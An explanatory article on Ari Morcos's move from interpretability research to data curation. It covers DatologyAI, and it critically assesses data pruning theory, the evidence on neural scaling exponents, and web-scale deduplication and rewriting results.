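# Ari Morcos on data curation and neural scaling laws

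## Who is Ari Morcos, and why did he turn from model design to data?

Ari Morcos is a neuroscientist turned machine-learning researcher who runs DatologyAI, a company that selects and rewrites the data other organisations use to train AI models. He argues that how good a model becomes depends largely on the choice of training data, and that models improve slowly with scale because much of any very large dataset repeats what the model has already learned. He thinks that with better-chosen data, the same model could learn much more from each example and cost much less to train.

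Morcos studied physiology and neuroscience as an undergraduate at the University of California, San Diego, where he worked on the birth of new neurons in adult brains. He finished his doctorate at Harvard in 2016 under Christopher Harvey, studying how populations of neurons in the mouse parietal cortex accumulate evidence before the animal makes a decision. He learned machine learning partly to analyse the huge recordings that such experiments produce, according to the show notes of the podcast Datacast, and met people from DeepMind by chance at a conference in 2015. He worked at DeepMind in London from 2016 to 2018, then at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, until 2023. That September he founded DatologyAI with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt. The company's first two funding rounds raised $11.65 million and $46 million, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Ari Morcos*.

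Morcos therefore has a commercial stake in his claim, but he held the core of it before he had a company to promote. At Meta, he was a joint senior author of *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), a paper on removing redundant examples before training. He had spent most of his career until then working on the networks themselves.

### Looking inside the network

In his early papers, Morcos brought a neuroscientist's question to artificial networks, asking how much any single neuron matters. For *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind silenced growing numbers of units (artificial neurons) and measured the drop in accuracy. Accuracy collapsed sooner in networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than in networks that had learned true ones. The team also found that a unit's class selectivity,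 meaning how much more strongly it responds to one category of image than to the others, was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

At Facebook (now Meta), he and Leavitt tested that observation experimentally. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), they added a term to the training objective that raised or lowered selectivity. Lowering it improved one network's test accuracy by more than 2%, and in another they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Raising it reduced accuracy in every network they tried. Many researchers had explained networks by pointing to selective neurons, but these networks did as well or better when their neurons were less selective.

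Leavitt and Morcos drew a broader criticism from this in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), arguing that their field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. One of their examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Other researchers had found that resetting all of a network's parameters to random values hardly changed many of these maps. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adopts the same standard and credits newer methods, which intervene on a network's internals, with coming closer to it.

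However, understanding a network's internals did not reliably lead to a better network. In an interview with the AI company Imbue (*Ari Morcos, DatologyAI*), Morcos said that a researcher who understands what makes an internal representation good can try to optimise for it, but that this often fails. Problems found in the data are easier to fix, because a researcher can remove the bad examples.

### Inductive bias, and what data does to it

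The other half of his research concerned inductive bias, which is any built-in preference that steers a model towards some solutions before it has seen the data. The standard example is the convolutional network, long the default for images. Its design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The network doesn't have to learn these assumptions from data, so it needs fewer examples.

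Morcos first looked for useful biases in a network's starting values. Researchers had found that a large network contains much smaller ones, nicknamed winning lottery tickets, which can match the full network's accuracy if they start from the right initial weights. Finding a ticket takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated rounds of training and deleting weights. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested whether a ticket found on one image dataset would work on another. Tickets often performed nearly as well on the new dataset as tickets found on it directly, which suggested that they carry biases of general use. Tickets from larger or more varied datasets transferred better. For example, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 each hold 50,000 small training images, but CIFAR-100 sorts them into a hundred categories instead of ten, and tickets from CIFAR-100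 consistently transferred better.

In work on analogies during his DeepMind years, he and his co-authors had also found that architecture affected how well a network generalised, but that the choice and presentation of data mattered more.

The clearest numbers come from *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, including Morcos and Leavitt), which set out to *add* a bias to vision transformers. These models let any patch of an image draw information from any other patch, with no built-in preference for neighbours. They do very well with plenty of data but poorly with little. The team wanted a model that did well with either, so they initialised most of the transformer's attention layers to behave like convolutions. They also gave each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) an adjustable gate that set how much it relied on position and how much on content. Training could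 then change the gate and move the head away from the convolutional pattern, which is why they called the bias soft. They compared the result with DeiT, an ordinary vision transformer, on shrinking fractions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a fair comparison, they repeated the smaller sets more often so that every model processed the same total number of images. The last column below is calculated from the two accuracies.

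| Share of ImageNet | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy | Relative gain in accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 37% | 20% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 24% | 22% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 12% | 22% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 5% | 14% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 2% | 7% |

The relative gain in accuracy shrinks from 37% to 2%, a pattern Morcos later described as data washing out the bias. Part of that fall occurs because a model at 80% accuracy has less room to improve than one at 35%. Measured in errors, the benefit holds steady up to about a third of ImageNet, then drops. The bias still helped a little on the full dataset, and the table shows no case where it did harm.

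Later that year, in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) asked where invariance comes from. A network is invariant to a change, such as shifting the picture sideways, if its internal description of the image stays the same. Convolution is supposed to make networks invariant to shifts, yet trained vision transformers were slightly more invariant to them than trained convolutional networks. Across most of the changes they tested, learning from the data contributed more than either the architecture or the usual practice of training on altered copies of each image. They compared trained networks with untrained ones, all on ImageNet, which isolates the effect of learning from data but doesn't show what effect a different dataset would have had.

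### The bitter lesson

By 2023, his biography at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, listed his latest subject as the properties of data and their effect on representations. He has since explained the change by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computation keep beating methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. Morcos told Imbue that he takes it to mean that strategies that use compute and data well outperform hand-designed ones. He found the lesson "very bitter" because he had spent much of his time trying to design better inductive biases.

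He reasons that a built-in assumption substitutes for evidence, so it helps most when data is scarce. It could decide the outcome for older models, which saw little data, but current models see enough to overwhelm it. In Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need*, another interview, he went further and argued that architectural biases can become harmful as data grows. This is plausible for hard biases, because a rule that the network cannot unlearn will exclude some good solutions. D'Ascoli and colleagues gave the same reason for making theirs soft. Independent evidence supports the milder claim that data overwhelms these biases. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that changing a transformer's proportions, even varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, barely altered its performance at a fixed number of parameters. However,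 they only varied the shape of one architecture, which is a weaker test than comparing different architectures.

A second development, self-supervised learning, made data look neglected as well as powerful. Morcos pointed to it in Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Algorithmic Data Curation*. A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of raw data, so it needs no human labels. Labelled datasets had a minimum quality because a person had looked at every item. Once developers could train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, nobody had looked at most of the data, and he thinks average quality fell while redundancy rose.

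One objection to curation is that choosing data by hand looks like the kind of human meddling Sutton warned against. Morcos agrees, and says algorithms must do the choosing because people are bad at judging which examples help a model and cannot compare billions of them with one another. This answers only part of the objection, because somebody still decides what the algorithm should look for. His argument also shows only that data matters far more than architecture, not that a selected dataset will beat a bigger one. Evidence for that has to come from how error falls as data grows.

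### What a scaling law says

A neural scaling law is an observed regularity in which a model's error falls predictably as data, model size or training compute grows. For data, when nothing else is holding the model back, it takes this form:

L ∝ P^(−v)

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model's loss is generally lower when it assigns higher probability, on average, to the actual next token. P is the number of training examples, and the exponent v sets how steeply the loss falls as P grows. This relation is a power law, so each tenfold increase in P cuts the loss by the same percentage.

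Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.095 for transformer language models. Sorscher and colleagues used that figure to illustrate how inefficient scaling is, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still quotes it. With ten times the data, the loss falls by about 20%, since 10^(−0.095) is about 0.80. The next tenfold increase removes 20% of what remains. Halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data, or 2^(1/0.095).

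These sums leave out the irreducible part of the loss, which comes from uncertainty in language that no model could remove. The percentages apply only to the rest of the loss, so if the irreducible part is large, the total falls by a smaller percentage. But a small fall in loss can bring a large improvement on practical tasks, as Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge, so a 20% cut may matter more than it sounds.

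Morcos attributes the slow decline to random sampling, which the laws assume. As a random dataset grows, the next example is less likely to contain anything new. Better data could help in two quite different ways.

Curation could act as a constant multiplier, say by making every example as useful as ten ordinary ones. The loss is then proportional to (10P)^(−v), and on a graph with logarithmic axes the line shifts sideways but keeps its slope. The loss is 20% lower at every scale, but cutting it by another 20% still takes ten times the data. For a model of fixed size, training compute grows in proportion to the number of examples processed, so the old method would also need ten times the compute to match the new one, which is a compute multiplier of ten.

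Better data could instead raise the exponent, which makes the line steeper. If v doubles to 0.19, ten times the data cuts the loss by about 35%, and halving the loss takes about 38 times the data instead of 1,500. The advantage also grows with scale. If the ordinary and improved methods reach the same loss at one million examples, the improved method with 10 million matches the ordinary one with 100 million, a tenfold saving. With 100 million, it matches the ordinary one with 10 billion, a hundredfold saving.

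Changing the model seems mostly to multiply error by a constant factor. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found that better architectures and optimisers shifted the error curve without changing its exponent. The exponent differed between domains, so it may be a property of the data.

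Recent theoretical work strengthens this hint. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent from how fast the correlation between tokens in a text fades with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. They obtained 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both figures agreed with the learning curves of the transformers they trained. The researchers suggest that many deep architectures may share an exponent on a given dataset and differ only by a constant factor.

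This is encouraging for Morcos, but it does not settle the matter. Cagnetta and colleagues worked at academic scale and tested each model on the same kind of text it had trained on. Simple stories may give a steeper curve because they are easier to predict. Morcos needs to show that a curated training set steepens the curve on an *unchanged* test. A comparison at a single dataset size cannot show this, because a steeper exponent and a constant multiplier look the same there.

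## Can choosing the training data make error fall faster than a power law?

Ben Sorscher and colleagues first used a simple mathematical model to work out whether better data selection could steepen the error curve, then compared datasets of many sizes in 2022. Sorscher and Robert Geirhos were equal first authors of the paper, Surya Ganguli and Morcos shared senior authorship, and Shashank Shekhar was the other author.

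Morcos and his coauthors studied data pruning, which means removing examples from a dataset before training. The score used to rank examples for removal is called a pruning metric. They wanted to achieve exponential scaling, where error falls by the same percentage for each fixed number of added examples. Cutting error from 3% to 2% might take ten times the data under a power law, but only a few well-chosen examples under exponential scaling.

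### The theory

The theory concerns a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Inputs with a total of exactly zero form its decision boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and supplies the correct labels. Another, the student, has to recover those weights from labelled examples. Pruning takes four steps:

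1. Draw a pool of P random inputs and label them with the teacher.
2. Train a "probe" student on the pool for a short time, and use it to compute each example's margin, m = y(J · x). Here x is the input, y is its label (+1 or −1) and J is the list of the probe's weights. Examples with small margins lie near the probe's boundary and count as hard.
3. Keep a fraction f of the pool, normally the hardest examples.
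4. Train a new student from scratch on those fP examples.

The new student's error depends only on the angle between its weights and the teacher's. At 18 degrees, a tenth of 180, it gets 10% of new examples wrong. Sorscher and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate this error for very large N, and simulations with N = 200 closely matched the result. Without pruning, error is proportional to 1/P, a power law with an exponent of 1.

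They began with a perfect probe, whose weights match the teacher's. Even then, keeping the hardest examples helps only if the pool is large relative to N. With a small pool, it does worse than choosing at random, and keeping the *easiest* examples works better. Easy examples determine roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones settle its exact position, which helps little until the student has learned the rough position. They saw the same switch with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Earlier researchers had probably missed it because they started from large datasets.

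Error keeps falling exponentially only if researchers prune a larger share of the pool as it grows. If they always keep the same fraction, say the hardest 20%, error at first falls exponentially as the pool grows, but then returns to a power law with the ordinary exponent of 1. In the long run, keeping a fixed fraction therefore lowers error by at most a constant factor. The kept examples fill a band around the boundary, and because the fraction is fixed, the band never narrows. A student that has located the boundary fairly well can already label most of the band correctly, so further examples from it add little. To keep learning quickly, the student needs examples from an ever narrower band, and only a larger pool contains enough of them.

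Sorscher and colleagues quantified this by measuring the information gained from each labelled example. Each example rules out some of the student weights that fitted all the earlier ones, and the information gained measures how much the remaining set shrinks. This gain falls towards zero in proportion to 1/P when examples are random, but settles at 1 nat when the best f is chosen at each dataset size, so each new example then shrinks the set by a factor of about 2.7. Because there are N weights to determine, roughly every N examples cut the error by a constant factor, so error falls exponentially.

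However, a two-way label can supply at most 0.69 nats of information by itself. The rest comes from the ranking, which carries some of the probe's information about the teacher. In the ideal case, the probe already matches the teacher exactly, so nobody would need to train another student.

A realistic probe is partly wrong, and its errors limit how far pruning can go. If its weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, it misclassifies about 5.6% of examples. The examples nearest its boundary are then not the ones nearest the true boundary, and stricter selection eventually stops bringing them closer to it. With a large pool, keeping less than 24% of the data doesn't help further. At 20 degrees, or about 11% misclassified, the limit is 46%. Error falls exponentially at first, then follows a power law again. The team found a similar pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.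 The results were limited by a power law when they scored the images with a probe trained for only 4 passes through the data, but beat that power law when the probe was trained for 40.

### Tests on real networks

Sorscher and colleagues trained ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, varying the size of the initial dataset and the fraction of it they kept. On all three, the best combinations gave lower error than the power law fitted to results on unpruned data. They trained another 300 models on SVHN to trace the curve of lowest achievable error more finely, and an exponential fitted that curve much better than a power law did. The ImageNet result was weaker with the other pruning metrics they tried than with their best one.

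These curves are good evidence that selection beats random sampling over the range they cover, but weaker evidence that exponential scaling would continue. The theory predicts that even with an imperfect metric or a fixed f, error falls exponentially at first before returning to a power law. Distinguishing these cases would require larger pools than the fixed-size datasets provided.

Pruning also worked when the team moved a model from one task to another. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat fine-tuning on the whole dataset. Pruning the initial training data worked too. ResNets that first trained on half of ImageNet did as well on CIFAR-10 as those that first trained on all of it.

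The team compared ten pruning metrics on ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Training on the full dataset gave 90.8%.

| Metric | What makes an example hard | Keeping 80% | Keeping 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model gets it right only if it trained on it | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Supervised prototypes | It is far from the average of its class | 90.5% | 88.9% |
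| Self-supervised prototypes | It is far from the nearest cluster centre | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Active learning | A group of models is uncertain about it | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| EL2N, 1 model | The model's error on it is large early in training | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Influence, summed | It has a large total effect on test predictions | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Forgetting | Models learn it and then lose it again | 90.1% | 89.1% |
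| *Random choice* | – | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Influence, maximum | It has a large effect on some test prediction | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| EL2N, 20 models | As above, averaged over 20 models | 89.7% | 88.7% |
| DDD | Many of ten varied models get it wrong | 89.1% | 88.5% |

Accuracy varied by about half a percentage point either way when the same model was trained repeatedly, so many of these differences mean little. Three of the ten metrics did worse than random choice at 80%, and none came close to full-dataset accuracy at 60%. The team suggests that ImageNet is a difficult test because its creators had already filtered out uninformative images.

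Memorisation did best at 80%, but it takes a lot of computation and, like all the earlier metrics, requires labels. The team developed the self-supervised metric to address both problems. A network trained without labels turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar images lie close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and an image's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Typical images near a centre count as easy and redundant, and outliers count as hard. With this metric, the team could drop 20% of ImageNet without reducing performance beyond the usual variation between runs.

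Every metric removed far more images from some classes than from others, which lowered accuracy. The team corrected for this by guaranteeing each class at least half the images it would have had if all classes had been pruned equally. On unlabelled data, a similar correction would have to use clusters instead of classes.

### Which exponent changes?

In a conference talk, *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, Morcos (2026) called the paper the proof of principle for DatologyAI and summed up its result as "You can change the exponent." Under the conditions above, the claim holds for the number of examples a model trains on, but the result is much weaker for the number of examples that somebody has to collect.

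Suppose error is proportional to P^(−v), where P is the number of examples in the pool, and a method can shrink the pool to √P examples without losing accuracy. If K is the number kept, then P = K², and error is proportional to K^(−2v). The exponent has doubled, but reaching a given error still takes as large a pool as before. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) contains a simulation of almost this case, in which replacing d examples with about 16√d weighted ones doubled the exponent. If a method could shrink the pool to log P examples, error would fall exponentially with K, again without reducing the amount of data collected.

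Selection can sometimes improve the exponent for the pool too. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) analysed a linear classifier trained to minimise squared error. When it trains on the whole pool, its error falls only as P^(−1/2). When it trains on just the 2N hardest examples, as ranked by a perfect metric, its error falls as P^(−1), which is the best possible rate in this setting but still a power law. The perceptron in the 2022 theory uses a different training rule and reaches that rate without pruning, so selection cannot improve its exponent for the pool.

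In Dohmatob's result, the number of examples kept stays at 2N however large the pool becomes, so all the improvement comes from searching more data. Halving the error requires doubling the pool. In a simple model of this kind, exponential scaling would mean that each fixed batch of extra training examples halves the error, but ten halvings would require a pool about a thousand times larger.

Pruning therefore saves computation in training, which is a real benefit if data is plentiful and computation is scarce. Sorscher and colleagues found that the training time for perceptrons was proportional to the number of examples kept, and that image classifiers learned at nearly the same rate per pass on pruned data as on the full set. They called the second finding preliminary. Scoring the whole pool also takes computation, which they proposed to spread across many models by pruning a dataset once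 and training them all on it. Morcos told his audience that the horizontal axis of a learning curve could equally show data, compute, time or money. This is misleading for pruning, which reduces the computation needed for training but not the amount of data needed in the pool.

It is also unclear whether a language model's exponent can change at all. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for almost any text, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the amount of training data. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, because it slows learning when one answer should get nearly all the probability. (Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 is lower than one third partly because they did not subtract the irreducible loss.) If Liu and Gore are right, better data would change only the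 constant in front of the power law.

Liu and Gore found that an exponent of one third fitted three families of language models well, but they did not compare pruned and unpruned versions of the same dataset, which would test whether choosing the data changes how fast error falls. Their view also conflicts with that of Cagnetta and colleagues, who derived different exponents for different texts. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) is closer to Morcos's position. It ties the exponent to how unevenly patterns occur in the data, which suggests that pruning could raise the exponent, but it leaves demonstrating this to future work.

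### When pruning does harm

The 2022 theory assumes that the task is linear and every label is correct. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, examined what happens when these assumptions don't hold. They started from other researchers' finding that most pruning metrics do worse than random selection when 30% or less of the data is kept. This is a problem for Sorscher and colleagues, because exponential scaling depends on keeping ever smaller fractions of the data.

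This happens because a strict cut-off removes whole regions of the data. However large the pool grows, the model never sees an example from those regions, so it learns a different distribution from the one it will face. A random sample still draws from every region. Ayed and Hayou proved that if a metric uses labels and the network is large enough, keeping less than a certain fraction of the data leaves the model worse than the best achievable one, even with unlimited data. Random pruning has no such threshold. The proof doesn't cover the self-supervised metric, which ignores labels, but a model trained on its selection still learns nothing directly about the regions it excludes.

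Noisy labels make the problem worse, because a wrongly labelled example looks hard. In one experiment, Ayed and Hayou assigned each point's label partly at random and kept the 20% of points with the largest errors. Most of the points they kept had the less likely label for their position, so the training set showed roughly the opposite of the true relationship between position and label.

They also trained small networks on three artificial datasets. Pruning beat the power law on the linear one, as Sorscher and colleagues would expect, but did poorly on the nonlinear and noisy ones when they kept only a small fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three pruning metrics they tested generally did worse than random selection when less than about 30% of the data was kept.

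As a partial remedy, they used a tenth of the training budget for random examples from the rejected data and gave those examples extra weight. In the noisy-label experiment, this method needed two to three times less data than random choice at moderate levels of pruning. When they kept only 10% of the data, random choice still did better. They left open whether any such mixture could make error fall faster than a power law.

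The proofs apply to a network of fixed size as data grows. Developers usually enlarge both together, so the proofs do not rule out exponential scaling in practice. The fine-tuning result on 10% of CIFAR-10 also shows that severe pruning can work if the model has already learned a great deal from other data.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, brought label quality into the theory. They separated the source of the labels from the selector that judges difficulty, and allowed either to be wrong. They compared small and large datasets with accurate and inaccurate labels. Training on everything gave the lowest error in three of the four combinations, but keeping only hard examples was better when the data was both abundant and accurately labeled. If a fixed share of the data must be discarded, keeping the easy examples is best when the labels are poor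 and the selector is good.

They found a similar switch on ImageNet, using a trained network both to label images and to select them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that network had learned from 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. This agrees with the theory, but the larger training set also made the network a better labeller, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of more data and better labels.

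Dohmatob and colleagues used the same idea to explain seemingly conflicting published results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 problems chosen from a set of 59,000 scored 56.7%, against 53.3% with the full set. But on the hardest AIME questions, other researchers found that 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a million gave 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model already had the skills for most questions and needed only a little refinement, while the hardest ones required skills it had yet to learn. They proposed this after the results were known, and the training sets came from different sources, so it is a plausible interpretation rather than a test of the idea. If it is right, the same dataset can be abundant for one task and scarce for another, and no single pruned version will suit both. Morcos likewise told his audience that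 a dataset can be optimal only for a particular set of tasks.

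## How well does data curation work at the scale of the web?

Sorscher and colleagues ran their largest pruning tests on ImageNet, which has about a million images. Datasets taken from the web can hold hundreds of millions of images or trillions of words. On Infinite Curiosity Pod, Morcos described three kinds of data worth removing from such a collection:

- Semantic duplicates carry the same information in a different form. Two shops might crop and recolour the same product photo, for example.
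- Redundant examples are separate items that teach much the same thing, such as photos of two golden retrievers in two parks.
- Bad data makes the model worse.

One copy of a duplicate is enough, but a model needs some redundancy to learn how much a concept varies. Morcos compares elephants, which all look fairly similar, with dogs, which come in many shapes, sizes and colours. The right number of pictures for learning about elephants is too few for dogs. Bad data is hard even to define without labels. For example, a model that fixes bugs may need to see some code that doesn't compile, even though such code seems obviously bad.

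### Removing near-copies

The method for duplicates comes from *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), which Morcos co-wrote at Meta. It has four steps:

1. Use an existing model to turn every item into an embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings into thousands of clusters with the k-means algorithm.
3. Within each cluster, measure the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.
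4. Treat pairs above a chosen similarity as duplicates, and keep one item from each group.

Clustering makes this feasible. Comparing 440 million images with one another would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons, but comparing them only within each of 50,000 clusters takes fewer than 5 trillion. The method misses duplicates that land in different clusters. This seems to matter little, since models did about equally well whether the team used 10,000 clusters or 70,000.

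Abbas and colleagues applied the method to LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. They trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on the full collection and on the half that remained after strict deduplication. Both models made the same number of passes through their data, so training the second took half the computation. On ImageNet, whose labels neither model had trained on, accuracy was 68.7% with all the data and 68.3% with half. Average accuracy over 24 tasks rose from 54.1% to 54.6%. Finding the duplicates took about 1% as much computation as training on the full collection.

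The savings were much smaller for text. The team saved 10% to 15% of the computation when training small language models on C4, a collection of web pages. C4's creators had already removed repeated passages, so there was less redundant text left to remove. The saving measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to what curation would save on another.

Other developers have adopted the method. NVIDIA includes it in its data-preparation software, and its researchers used a version of it on video for *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), removing about 30% of their training data. The method's fixed similarity threshold can discard useful documents that merely resemble each other. *CuraWeb* (2026) replaced the threshold with a weighted vote for borderline cases, which preserved more technical documents.

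### Thinning out redundant data

In *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023), Morcos and his colleagues at Meta turned to redundancy in text. They first ran SemDeDup and dropped a quarter of the documents. Then they clustered the rest again and removed those nearest the cluster centres, using the self-supervised metric from the 2022 paper. The second clustering was important because, before deduplication, pages built from a single template, such as automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes, had formed dense clusters of their own. Distance from the centre of such a cluster is a poor guide to how typical a document is of its topic.

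The team used D4 to choose a quarter of the documents in a large web crawl, then trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. This model matched one trained on randomly chosen documents after 20% fewer training steps, a compute multiplier of 1.25. Its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was also 2% higher by the end of training. The shorter training saved about 4,300 GPU hours, but computing the embeddings took 888 GPU hours, so the net saving was about 16%.

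D4 improved the model's performance on instructions and their answers, and on most text from outside the general web crawl. Performance got worse on held-out pages from the crawl itself, because the selection had thinned out the most typical pages. Tirumala and colleagues argue that the held-out pages are a poor test, since they closely resemble the training data and doing well on them did not correlate with doing well on practical tasks. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice of test can then decide whether a curated dataset appears to beat a random one.

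They also tested what to do when data runs out. With a budget of 40 billion tokens, they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters in three ways and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. One pass through 40 billion random tokens gave a perplexity of 14.19 on instructions and answers. Two passes through a random half of that data gave 14.37, and two passes through the half that D4 selected gave 13.85. Repeating well-chosen text was better than training on new random text, at least for two passes.

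Neither method adjusts for the difference between elephants and dogs. In *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024) treated each cluster of images as a concept and estimated its complexity by multiplying the average distance of its members from its centre by its distance from neighbouring clusters. They kept more images from clusters with high scores. They also used SemDeDup and removed images whose captions fitted them poorly. The resulting CLIP model scored 64.1% on ImageNet, while a model trained on a standard version of LAION scored 63.0% and used more than three times as much computation (the new model needed 27.7% as much). On a separate benchmark for choosing data, the method beat the previous leader on three of four groups of tasks but had a slightly lower overall average.

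### From selecting data to rewriting it

DatologyAI combines such methods in a commercial service. It doesn't collect new data but improves public, licensed and customer-owned data in four stages, which Morcos calls clean, curate, create and compose:

1. Clean: remove broken or very short documents, and any text that overlaps with the benchmarks used for testing.
2. Curate: score quality, balance topics, reduce redundancy and favour data that suits the intended tasks.
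3. Create: rewrite the best documents in new formats, because the selected set is usually too small.
4. Compose: decide how much of each source to use, and in what order. Large models commonly train in at least three phases with different mixtures.

Morcos says developers publish little about curation because they have a strong incentive to keep their methods private. DatologyAI's papers describe much of its process only in outline, so outsiders can't rebuild its datasets from them. The company also sells the service whose benefits it measures.

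Its most detailed account of the third stage is *BeyondWeb* (2025). A language model takes an existing document, such as an article about a corporate takeover, and rewrites it in another form, such as a set of true-or-false questions. The facts come from the document, so the model doesn't need to contain them. Using a model with more than 3 billion parameters brought little further benefit.

The DatologyAI team trained models of three sizes on BeyondWeb and on four alternatives. RedPajama is web text with very little filtering. WRAP is an earlier rewriting method, used here to turn web pages into questions and answers. Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, stories and blog posts that a language model wrote from prompts. Nemotron-Synth is NVIDIA's collection of rewritten high-quality pages. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

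| Training data | 1B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3B parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8B parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| WRAP | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

At the largest size, the BeyondWeb model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model trained on 180 billion. DatologyAI describes this as training 7.7 times faster. The speedup over Nemotron-Synth is 2.7 times. The second comparison is more useful to a developer who already uses good data, because the team chose RedPajama for its lack of curation. Both figures count only training tokens, not the computation needed to rewrite the documents, although a developer could reuse the rewritten documents to train many models.

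These are multipliers at particular budgets, and they don't show that the exponent changed. If BeyondWeb made the error curve steeper, its lead should grow with scale. Its lead over RedPajama was 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 percentage points at the three model sizes, and its lead over Nemotron-Synth was 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6. Neither shows a clear trend. The smallest model was trained on far more tokens than the others, so this is only a rough check.

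In smaller experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on two passes through 10 billion tokens of good web text reached an accuracy of 45.5%. Training on one pass plus a rewritten version of the same text raised accuracy to 49.2%, and the full BeyondWeb method raised it to 50.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting good text instead of repeating it. This mechanism differs from the pruning that Morcos and his coauthors studied in 2022.

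### Images, languages and rival models

DatologyAI's 2026 results include controlled tests, in which the team changed only the data, and comparisons with models that other developers had built with different methods and much larger budgets.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) contains both. Vision-language models answer questions about images. The team started with about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public dataset, and trained each model on 25 billion tokens of either the original data or a curated version. The table shows average results on 20 benchmarks. The Qwen3.5-4B figures come from Morcos's talk rather than the paper.

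| Curated model | Compared with | Difference in accuracy | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Same model, original data | +13.0 points | Equal |
| 2B | Same model, original data | +11.7 points | Equal |
| 4B | Same model, original data | +14.0 points | Equal |
| 2B | InternVL3.5-2B | +9.9 points | About 17 times less |
| 2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.8 points | About 87 times less |
| 4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Within about 1 point | 145 times less |

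The first three rows are good evidence that the data made a large difference. Part of the gain came from preparing for particular kinds of test, since the team designed some of its synthetic data around the task formats of 11 of the 20 benchmarks. The 2B model's accuracy rose by 15.4 points on those 11 and by 7.2 on the other nine. Much of the 15.4-point gain came from four tests of locating objects in a picture, and the gain on the remaining seven of the 11 was 4.8 points. A gain of 5 to 7 points from data alone is still substantial.

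The figure of 145 is much harder to interpret. DatologyAI built its model on top of Qwen3, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, and the compute figure leaves out that earlier training. The rival models, unlike DatologyAI's, had also been trained further to follow instructions and reason. This should have helped them on the benchmarks, but it also served purposes that the 20 benchmarks don't measure. The ratio compares two development programmes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

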